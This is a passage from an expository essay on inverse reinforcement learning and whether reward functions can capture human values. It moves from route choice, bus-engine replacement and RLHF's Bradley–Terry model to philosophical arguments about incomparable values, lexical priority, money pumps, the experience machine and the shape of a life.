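A driver has three equally good routes to work. At the first junction, the driver can take the main road, or turn towards a second junction and choose between two lanes there. With $\beta = 1$, the Bayesian model predicts that half of drivers take the main road and a quarter take each lane. The maximum entropy model predicts that a third take each route. Because the models rest on different assumptions about how drivers plan, the same behaviour can imply different rewards. If we observe half of drivers on the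 main road and a quarter on each lane, the first model implies that the routes are equally good, and the second implies that the main road is better than either lane by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

### Dynamic discrete choice in economics

Economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. The best-known early example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An old engine costs more to run and may break down with passengers on board, but a replacement is expensive. Rust treated the engine's mileage as the state and looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's actual decisions most probable. For every set of costs he tried, a computer had to solve Zurcher's whole planning problem again.

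A perfect planner in Rust's model would always make the same decision at the same mileage, but Zurcher didn't. Rust explained this by saying that Zurcher knew things about each bus that weren't in the data. His model therefore includes a "shock" in each action's reward. The decision maker sees this shock and the economist doesn't. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each action has exactly the Boltzmann form. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) conclude that maximum entropy IRL and this kind of economic model are nearly the same mathematically.

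An economist would think that the man who went without a doughnut on two days had some reason, perhaps a large breakfast. A computer scientist using Boltzmann rationality as a theory of error would think that he made two mistakes. His purchases fit both accounts equally well, but the difference matters if a machine is going to do his shopping. On the economist's account, the machine should find out what was different about those two days. On the computer scientist's, it should buy him a doughnut every day.

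The best evidence for the economists' approach comes from predictions about new situations. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to Mexican families who were not receiving a school subsidy, then used it to predict quite accurately how the subsidy changed the behaviour of families who were. A model that only summarised past behaviour could not have made this prediction, because the families it was fitted to received no subsidy. The result supports the claim that estimated preferences can predict choices, but it doesn't show whether they measure how well a family's life goes.

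### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the largest published study of IRL in a real setting in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. The states are about 200 million stretches of road, and the actions are the turns between them. They trained the program on 110 million trips people took using the app's navigation. The largest version of the reward function had 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every turn.

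The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent that people quote from this study is a relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, a system that minimised travel time and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns matched about 43 per cent of routes. The study's method matched about 50 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in selected cities.

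Choosing a route suits IRL unusually well. The program is given the traveller's destination and what each turn leads to. Trips are short enough to need no discounting, and drivers repeat similar choices many times. A reward function is also far more compact than a policy here, because the best turn at a junction depends on the destination, but how unpleasant an unpaved road is mostly doesn't. By contrast, the woman of 58 decides whether to leave her job perhaps once, and she can't know what will follow.

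Even so, some of the learned rewards aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a good route as private because of a gate that never closes. The program cancelled out this error by learning a large reward for the gated stretch, so the reward doesn't show that drivers like gates. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so some of what the program learned may be their willingness to follow the app.

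The results also provide little evidence about how drivers think. In the test cities, the best Bayesian, maximum entropy and combined methods each matched about 50 per cent of driving routes, within half a percentage point of each other. The combined method did slightly better when it assumed that drivers weigh up all the options for the next ten steps and use a simpler rule beyond that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this.

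### What perfect rationality leaves open

Suppose the woman never made a mistake and we could watch her for ever. Her behaviour would still fit the zero reward, and it would fit any positive rescaling of her true rewards. A less obvious ambiguity is reward shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $E[\Phi(s')]$ is the average of $\Phi$ over the possible next states. The change acts like a loan, which a person receives on the way into a state and repays on the way out. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

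In the earlier two-state example, setting $\Phi$ to 0 for being in work and −20 for being out of it gives the woman quite different rewards:

| | Original rewards | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a year at work | 5 | 5 |
| Reward for leaving to care | 20 | 0.4 |
| Reward for a year out of work | 2 | 3.97 |
| Value of staying | 250 | 250 |
| Value of leaving | 235.1 | 235.1 |
| Value of leaving if the employer holds the job open | 265 | 245.4 |

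Under the original rewards, she longs to look after her mother but dreads unemployment. Under the shaped rewards, she gets almost nothing from the care and minds unemployment less. She stays in her job either way, and prefers staying by the same margin. Her choices would differ only if she were offered leave with her job held open, which she would accept only under the original rewards.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves, for the maximum entropy model, that any reward function consistent with the behaviour gives the same differences in value between policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Even the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as its reward. For the doughnut buyer that gives −0.22 for buying and −1.61 for not buying, a difference of 1.39 again.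 This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, so a good fit is no evidence that someone has a reward function of the kind the model assumes.

The choice of reward can matter a great deal in a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy learned by imitation failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the ant's legs. When they instead used a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the original environment, the ant developed a new way of crawling.

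An unknown discount factor adds another ambiguity. If the woman leaves her job, the year of care must be worth at least 34.9 to her with a discount factor of 0.98, but only 14.1 with a discount factor of 0.8. We can't tell from this one decision whether she cares a great deal about her mother or just gives little weight to the future.

Economists often settle these questions by assuming a value for the discount factor and a known reward, such as zero, for one action in each state, typically doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

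Observing people in varied environments is a better solution. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if someone chooses as in the maximum entropy model, observing them act on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments identifies that function up to an added constant. Observing them under two different discount factors can also work, though it would be hard to find a person who had both. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the program choose the environments. It tries each available one in turn, then requests demonstrations in those that are expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward the most. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

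Varying the environment works well in a robotics laboratory, where someone can change an object's weight or a surface's friction. Nobody can observe how the same woman would have spent her late fifties in a different job market. Economists can compare women who face different employers or leave policies, but they must assume that the women share a reward function or differ only in ways the model includes.

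### What the method assumes about the person

Identifying a reward function in this way requires several assumptions about the person, including that the reward stays fixed. If the man bought doughnuts for eight days and then gave up sugar, an average over ten days describes neither his old preference nor his new one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows the reward to change over time, but this makes the ambiguity worse, since a different reward at each step could explain almost any behavior. One of the paper's solutions is to look for the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times. That is sensible for a robot with a sequence of tasks, but a person's priorities may change gradually.

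The modeller also has to know what the person believes. Someone who buys a doughnut in the mistaken belief that it contains no egg may not want a doughnut with egg in it. Modellers usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that attributes their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about which serves win. The economists who did the study could infer those beliefs only because they took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. When a person's goals are also unknown, the modeller has to infer both the goals and the beliefs from the same behaviour.

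A third assumption is about planning, or how the person gets from a reward function to an action. Rawat and Rust observe that humans evidently aren't perfect optimisers if AlphaZero can beat all of them at chess. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer the more reward they lose. It doesn't allow for a man who always buys a doughnut when he is tired and always regrets it. A researcher can assume a different planning rule, but can't tell from behaviour alone which rule is right if the reward is unknown too. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops the classical assumption that the person acts in isolation, and treats the human and the robot as partners who share the human's reward.

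The planning rule includes the discount factor and the time horizon, which is how far ahead the person looks. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu find that the horizon a modeller assumes critically affects the accuracy of the inferred reward. Someone who saves little for retirement might care little about being comfortable in old age, or might care a lot but not think that far ahead.

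The state must also include everything that matters to the choice. If the man skips the bakery whenever a colleague brings in cake, and the data don't mention the cake, his steady liking for sweet things looks inconsistent. The Nottingham gate was the same kind of mistake, but about a road. The missing item could also be a promise or a bereavement that no dataset records. Errors in any of these assumptions can distort the inferred reward, and more data of the same kind won't necessarily fix this.

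Finally, the method assumes that choices express what the person values. Unlike the other assumptions, this one could be false even if the model predicted every choice perfectly. Suppose we knew the man's beliefs, his planning rule and everything else that affects his choices, and found that a strong desire for doughnuts explained them best. He might still say that he wishes he didn't have that desire. This matters for a machine that is supposed to act on his behalf, even though an economist interested in bakery sales could ignore it.

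### Learning from comparisons of AI answers

IRL needs someone to demonstrate the task, but people can often recognise good performance that they couldn't produce. In an example from The Gradient, anyone can see whether a simulated runner is running properly, but few people could specify the movements of its joints. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots, people therefore pick the better of two answers.

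The standard way to turn these comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. If people prefer $A$ in 80 comparisons out of 100, then $r(A) - r(B) = \ln 4$, as with the doughnut. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the answers so that the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Only differences in score affect the comparisons, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to the same question changes nothing.

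Using the formula means accepting its assumptions about people. A single reward model usually represents everyone who made the comparisons. If 80 people firmly prefer $A$ and 20 firmly prefer $B$, the model learns the same difference in reward, 1.39, as it would from one hesitant person who picked $A$ in 80 of 100 comparisons. A fixed $\beta$ implies that a given difference in quality is equally easy to see in every pair, although people surely make more mistakes comparing two long proofs than two short greetings.

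Beliefs also affect which answer a person prefers. Someone who doesn't notice an error may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and the reward model then learns to score confidence highly. The person comparing the answers judges each one as a whole, so they don't need a discount factor, but they do have to foresee what will happen to someone who follows the advice, and they may know nothing about that user beyond the question on the screen. If they pick the more flattering of two answers, the choice counts as evidence in the model that they value flattery.

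## The view that human values have no common scale

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person has a ranking of the options for an observer to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that people always have one. In her talk *How To Make Hard Choices* (2014), she describes choosing between careers in law and philosophy. She drew a line down a yellow pad and tried to think of the reasons for each, but couldn't work out which was better. She became a lawyer because it was safer, and later became a philosopher.

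Two goods can be placed on a common scale even if they have no common unit. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Harutyunyan and Ho ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same "currency". Most people can say which they would rather have on a given morning, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows how to construct a scale from such preferences. The theorem's completeness axiom fails only if there are options a person can't rank at all, not even as equally good.

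### The small-improvement argument

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, compares a career in investment banking with one in interior design. Suppose a woman has thought about both and finds neither better overall. We might conclude that she finds them equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out in numbered steps, tests this by adding a year-end bonus to the banking job:

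1. Banking is neither better nor worse than design.
2. Banking with a bonus is better than banking without one.
3. Banking with a bonus is still not better than design.
4. If banking and design were equally good, banking with a bonus would be better than design, which step 3 denies.
5. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good.

Step 3 can't be true if each career's utility is a single number. If banking and design both have a utility of 50 and the bonus adds 1, banking with the bonus has 51 and wins. It would win even if the bonus were one dollar.

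If the woman's preferences follow the same pattern, they break the completeness axiom. She doesn't prefer either career, and she isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, she would choose banking as soon as it came with a bonus. Her preferences can still be transitive, since nothing in the example makes them circular.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One reply is that one of the careers is better and the woman just can't tell which. Chang answers with an example meant to rule out ignorance. In Goodman's retelling, someone has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which is tastier. Neither seems tastier, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it seem tastier than the sorbet. The example is convincing for desserts, because nobody knows better than the eater how good they taste, but less so for careers, since nobody knows how thirty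 years in either would turn out.

Many philosophers, including John Broome, think such cases are vague. "Better career" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be indeterminate which career is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the argument can't distinguish this vagueness from incomparability. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding where baldness begins, but declaring banking the better career leaves open how the two careers compare. Defenders of vagueness say the question feels open because so much depends on it, but Chang thinks it also feels open when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings, where little depends on the answer.

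Who is right about this matters less for a reward function. If "better career" is vague, it can be made precise in several acceptable ways, each with its own complete ranking, and the woman's values don't determine which to use. A single reward function would still add something that her values don't contain. There is one correct ranking to find only if the problem is ignorance.

Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She uses "incomparable" more narrowly than most, only for options that stand in none of these four relations. To argue that options on a par are comparable, she starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, she then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down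 to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small difference in quality can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Critics reply that this resembles the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

Even if two careers are on a par, a person's preferences may be complete. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two things are on a par when a person can rationally prefer either. A woman who firmly prefers design would then have an ordinary utility function, although another woman could just as reasonably prefer banking. So we also need evidence that people's preferences have gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites empirical work from 2019 and 2023 that found such gaps.

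### Refusing to trade at any price

Suppose a woman has promised her mother never to put her in a nursing home. She ranks options first by whether they keep the promise and uses money only to break ties, so no amount of money would persuade her to break it. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. She can rank any two options, so her preferences are complete, but they violate the continuity axiom.

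Let $K^+$ be keeping the promise and receiving $1,000, $K$ keeping the promise and receiving nothing, and $N$ breaking it. Continuity requires a probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between $K$ for certain and a gamble with a chance $p$ of $K^+$ and $1-p$ of $N$. For any $p$ below 1 she refuses the gamble, because she might end up breaking the promise. At $p = 1$ she accepts it, because she is certain to keep the promise and receive $1,000. No value of $p$ makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity. If we give $K^+$ a utility of 1 and $N$ a utility of 0, $K$ must have a utility of at least $p$ for every $p$ below 1. Its utility must then be 1, the same as that of $K^+$, although she prefers $K^+$.

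Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that no real-valued function can represent some lexical orderings. Suppose the woman ranks outcomes first by the share of her mother's care that she provides herself, and uses money only to break ties. A function representing her ranking would have to give each share its own interval of numbers, so that more money could score higher within it, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more possible shares between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so not every share can have its own interval.

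If no offer will exceed $1 million and nothing is uncertain, a modeller can predict every choice correctly by valuing the promise at $1,000,001. But the same model predicts that she will sell if offered $2 million.

Few people give anything strict priority when their choices involve risk. A woman who gave strict priority to her promise to look after her mother would turn down any sum of money to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it. If she drives across town to save $10 on groceries, she risks an accident that would leave her unable to keep the promise. Making the trip suggests that she gives the promise a very large but finite weight.

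The philosopher Joseph Raz explains such refusals differently. A man offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month will probably be indignant. Raz thinks that believing companionship and money can't be compared is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship outranks money, because then anyone who took the money would be irrational. On this account the refusal reveals a gap in the man's ranking, so completeness fails. The account would also explain how the same man could take a job abroad for a month without feeling that he had sold anything. A reward function could represent the difference between the two cases, but it would have to include what accepting the offer means, as well as the month and the money. Chang objects that Raz makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

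### Parity and machine learning

Goodman argues that hard choices limit what machine learning can do, because every machine-learning system needs an objective function that reduces its results to a single number. If Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, the standard model implies that she likes the pie at least as much. Since she also prefers pie with cream to plain pie, the model predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par, neither inference is reliable.

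Suppose Alice picks plain pie over sorbet half the time, and pie with cream over plain pie 80 per cent of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, the pie and the sorbet have equal rewards and the cream adds 1.39, so the model predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet 80 per cent of the time. If the desserts are on a par, she might still choose pie with cream over sorbet only about half the time. An experiment could check this, but a result near half wouldn't prove parity, since people may make more random errors when they compare very different things.

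A more serious problem for learning a person's reward function is that making a hard choice may create the preference. Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. Someone who commits to a career in design, perhaps for the independence it offers, gives herself a new reason to choose it, and this may make it the better career for her. Someone who drifts into design chooses it for reasons that already existed, without committing to any of them. If Chang is right, no observation of a person before she commits could reveal the preference that her commitment creates.

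Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. His main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and a mathematical result shows that three common conditions generally can't all be met at once. Goodman infers that some of the definitions are on a par and that people must therefore commit to one. But conflict alone doesn't show that definitions are on a par. Safety and punctuality also conflict in a driverless taxi, yet its designers can decide how much delay is acceptable. Even if the definitions are on a par, a machine could leave them unranked and ask a person to decide.

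### Kind, dignified and other thick concepts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons. Those reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "healthy", "beautiful", "kind" and "dignified", which both describe something and evaluate it. "Better" is a thin concept, because it evaluates without describing.

Suppose two daughters have an equally strong preference for looking after their mother at home over moving her to a nursing home. One thinks it would be unkind to take her away from her friends, and the other thinks it undignified for strangers to wash her. The same two numbers, one for each option, represent both daughters' preferences. If a nursing home opens on their mother's street, the first daughter may change her mind and the second probably won't, but we couldn't predict this difference from the numbers for the original options.

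A defender of reward functions can treat kindness and dignity as features, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, first, that a weighted sum assumes people can always trade one value for another and, second, that these concepts aren't observable quantities like speed. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. The second objection shows that the function would be hard to write down or learn, but not that it doesn't exist, since a rule that assigns numbers to situations can involve any amount of calculation.

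One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options on each concept separately, such as how kind or how dignified each option is. The person then combines these judgements as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally acts on the resulting partial ranking. Large language models might supply approximate versions of the concepts, because they learn from human writing how people use the words for them.

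### Several numbers instead of one

Another option is to give each outcome a list of numbers, one per value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program first learns what each value means from experts' comparisons, such as which of two routes is more sustainable. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight they give each value.

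In their example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway. The method can explain this choice in terms of the two values, which an ordinary learned reward can't. But once the program adds up the scores, each route has a single number again, so any two routes can be ranked. The method also assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value, which is doubtful for a thick concept like fairness.

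To allow for incomparability, we can stop before choosing the weights. Suppose the driver's values don't determine whether efficiency should count twice or three times as much as sustainability. One route is then better only if it wins with both weights. The table adds a city route that is slightly faster, with an efficiency of −1.75:

| Weight on efficiency | City route | Slightly faster city route | Motorway |
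|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.6 | −5.5 | −5.4 |
| 3 | −7.4 | −7.25 | −7.5 |

The faster city route beats the original under both weights. But neither city route beats the motorway under both weights, and the motorway doesn't beat either city route under both. Two ordinary utility functions are therefore enough to produce the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

A set of utility functions preserves most of the mathematics of the single-number view, including expected utility. The philosopher Caspar Hare gives a case that shows how. Suppose that option $X$ gives a woman banking with a bonus if a coin lands heads and design with a bonus if it lands tails. Option $Y$ gives her design on heads and banking on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, she can't say that $X$ has given her the better career. But every utility function in her set that values the bonuses favours $X$, because

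$$\tfrac12 u(\text{banking}^+) + \tfrac12 u(\text{design}^+) > \tfrac12 u(\text{banking}) + \tfrac12 u(\text{design}),$$

where the plus sign means "with a bonus". Hare also thinks she should choose $X$.

A machine must not treat such a set as uncertainty about which function is true. If it took weights of 2 and 3 to be equally likely and averaged them, it would score the motorway at −6.45 and the other route at −6.5, and so recommend the motorway, although the driver has no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system with a complete ranking of careers might steer people towards certain careers before they have formed their own preferences.

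Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention representing utilities as intervals. Banking might have a utility of 40 to 60 and design 48 to 55. Options still share a single scale but no longer have exact positions on it. Whether a bonus makes banking better then depends on how intervals are compared. If an option is better only when its whole interval lies above the other's, banking with a bonus, at 41 to 61, is no better than banking without one. If an option is better whenever both ends of its interval are higher, the bonus is an improvement, and design remains unranked against both versions of banking.

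A ranking based on several rewards can still be complete. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including several with multiple rewards, and all 17 rank every pair of policies. The most general kind of multi-objective learning in their study can represent lexical priority, so it doesn't reduce everything to a single number, but its rankings are still complete. Using its full range may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 48 rewards for an environment with four states and three actions. The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

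### The money pump

The main argument that a rational agent must have complete preferences is that others could exploit the gaps. Suppose a woman has a banking job with a bonus, and someone offers her a design job in exchange. She prefers neither job to the other, so she may accept. She is then offered a banking job without a bonus, and she may accept for the same reason. She has now lost the bonus and gained nothing. If she then pays to get her first job back, the cycle can repeat, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the most extensive version of the argument is by Johan Gustafsson, who first argues for completeness and then relies on it to defend transitivity, continuity and independence.

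Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up banking with a bonus, she refuses banking without one. The money-pump argument rests on the assumption that a rational agent ignores options that are no longer available, and this rule violates it. Violating it is reasonable, because remembering what you gave up takes little effort and prevents a sure loss.

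Other answers depend on what is at stake. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career takes commitment, so someone who keeps switching doesn't really get the benefits of either. Broome sees nothing puzzling in the woman ending up worse off if she has changed her mind and disowns her earlier choice. Chang accepts the loss of the bonus in exchange for the freedom to change direction, as long as the careers are on a par. But this condition applies to each swap separately, so a long series of swaps could still leave her much worse off. The rule about rejected options seems safer for a machine that makes thousands of trades.

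The rule also makes gaps in a person's preferences hard to see. Suppose an observer watches the woman leave a banking job that pays a bonus for a job in design, and then refuse a banking job without the bonus. Her choices fit a complete ranking in which design is at least as good as banking with a bonus and better than banking without one. The observer could fit a reward function to them perfectly, although she might just as well have kept her first job.

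## The view that a life's meaning is not a sum of moments

Someone whose preferences have no gaps may still doubt that a reward function could represent what makes their life worth living. A reward function scores a life step by step, but several philosophers think meaning depends on things no single step contains, such as facts about the world outside the person's experience or connections between parts of a life.

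### More than good experiences

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that gives people any experience they choose. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, unaware of the tank, and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do things, not only feel that we are doing them. He thinks we also want to be a certain sort of person and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. On his view, someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, because they have done nothing in that time.

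Since a reward need not measure pleasure, a person with a reward function can refuse the machine. But the example restricts what the reward can depend on. The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues concerns histories of the agent's own observations and actions. Suppose one woman writes a novel, while another, who was put in the machine as she slept, only seems to write it. If everything they observe and try to do is the same, any reward calculated from their histories is the same too. Bowling and colleagues also give a version in which the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does. A designer who could see that only one of the women was in the machine could give them different rewards.

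Researchers have tested whether people would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent chose reality. But the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now unplug. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose it.

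De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, thinks that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk and prefer things to stay as they are. The prison is a poor test of this, since Nozick explicitly says that he isn't asking whether the machine is better than a dreadful alternative. Weijers instead asked whether a stranger called Boris should connect. In an early experiment, 45 of 93 students (48 per cent) said he should. With a story written to weaken the pull of the status quo, 75 of 124 (60 per cent) did. If the wording made no difference, a rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

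Preferring one's present life isn't always a bias. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep the relationships they already have, which seems reasonable. Other answers are harder to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's study ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that it would break down.

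Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experiences matter to well-being. Even if that theory is true, some people want their friendships and achievements to be real, and a reward function that counted only experiences would misrepresent what they want.

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks a meaningful life takes more than contact with reality. In her view, a person's life has meaning when they love something worth loving and actively engage with it. She discusses a version of the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill for ever. If they drugged him so that he loved the work, he would feel fulfilled, but Wolf thinks his life would still lack meaning because the work is worthless. A reward function could take account of worth, but a program that watched Sisyphus would learn that he loves pushing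 rocks, not whether the work is worth doing.

Some activities are worth doing mainly for their own sake, such as walking with a friend or solving a crossword. Rewarding a man for each crossword he finishes would favour looking up the answers, and rewarding him for each minute he spends on it would favour never finishing. He enjoys working towards the solution himself, so it would be better to reward him for each clue he solves unaided. This is awkward to specify, but it is still a reward for a single step.

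### Rising and falling lives

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argues that some of what makes a life good can't be found at any moment in it. He compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and slides through disasters in midlife to misery in old age. Even if each good or bad moment in one life had an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, Velleman thinks most people would say that the first life is better.

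If we divide each life into three stages, the rising life might be worth 1, 2 and 3, and the falling life 3, 2 and 1. Both add up to 6. A discount factor below 1 favours the wrong life. With a factor of 0.9 per stage,

$$1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 3 = 5.23, \qquad 3 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 1 = 5.61.$$

A factor above 1 would favour the rising life, which at 1.1 scores 6.83 to the falling life's 6.41. The philosopher Michael Slote similarly suggests that a good may count for more because it comes late. Velleman disagrees. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, and telling him nothing else. The politician probably wouldn't mind which, but he would care a great deal if he learned that the early success would come before a collapse, or that the late success would complete a long climb.

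Velleman thinks people who prefer the rising life would more likely explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than by saying that misery is worse in old age than in childhood. He therefore doubts that they are assuming a difference between the two lives' sums. He also argues that if moments simply added up, an unhappy childhood would permanently lower the best total a person could reach, yet we don't read the first chapters of a biography and conclude that its subject is "fifteen years in the hole". This second argument is less convincing, because a sum can start low and still leave room for a very good life.

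If a life's value is the sum of its moments, a long enough life of mild pleasure is better than a marvellous human life. Kraut (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, an oyster-like creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. If a marvellous human life is worth 100 a year for 85 years, an oyster that gets 1 a year has a higher total after 8,500 years. A discount factor of 0.98 prevents this, since the oyster's total can then never exceed 50, but it makes distant years count for almost nothing. It also doesn't address the objection that the oyster's life is a poor sort of life, however long it lasts.

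Nozick, in a later book, also prefers a life of increasing happiness and would give up some happiness to have one, though he might choose differently if a declining life had vastly more happiness. A modeller could represent this preference by adding up the happiness in each moment and giving a bonus for improvement, but Velleman argues that no such formula is enough.

### The two marriages

In one of Velleman's lives, you spend ten years in a troubled marriage, then divorce and immediately remarry happily. In the other, the same ten years of trouble lead to happiness with your first spouse. Suppose that each troubled year is worth −2 and that thirty years of contentment follow, each worth 5. Both lives then have the same yearly values in the same order, and each adds up to 130. Any formula that uses only how good each year is and when it comes must therefore score them equally, even if it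 discounts later years, gives extra weight to middle age, or adds a bonus for improvement.

Velleman thinks the second life may well be better. In the first, you regard the ten years as wasted, and in the second as the foundation of your happiness. To test whether the second life seems better because it fulfils your early wish to make the marriage work, he adds an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, which you had throughout the ten years but never acted on. Each life then fulfils one of your early wishes and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the life in which the efforts you actually made succeed.

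He makes the same point about learning from misfortune. Most people hope that learning from a tragedy will keep it from having been a complete waste, which an equally valuable lesson from a book can't do. If only the total mattered, the book would make up for the loss equally well, and a person invited to learn from the tragedy could reply that they would rather read the book. Similarly, a politician who wins office after years of struggle has something he would lack if he had won the lottery and retired, even if both made him equally happy.

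Velleman explains this by comparing moments to the different sides of a person's life. We can judge a woman's finances and her health separately, but we can't add the two judgements to find out how she is doing overall, because neither takes account of how her health affects what money is worth to her. In the same way, a judgement about one moment leaves out how that moment affects the value of others. He thinks that people have an interest in doing well now and a separate interest in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other, so he doesn't dismiss judgements about moments as mere approximations.

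Other philosophers agree that a rising slope isn't valuable in itself. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* compares the fictional Benjamin Button, who is born old and grows younger, with a man who lives through the same stages in the usual order. Each life is worth 52 in total. At any moment, we would rather be the man whose best years are still to come. But we would also be glad if Button's fortunes improved halfway through, which would give his life the shape of a V. We want a good future, and a rising slope is one way to have it.

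Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, argues that a rising slope is usually a sign of something else, such as a long-term project that succeeded. He compares a weekend that starts with a party and ends with a hangover to one in the reverse order. The second doesn't seem better. Nor does it seem to matter whether someone who is doing well throughout life gradually comes to enjoy a weekly glass of wine more or less. These are good objections to rewarding improvement as such, but they don't affect the marriage example, where the slopes are the same.

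### The violinist and the surgeon

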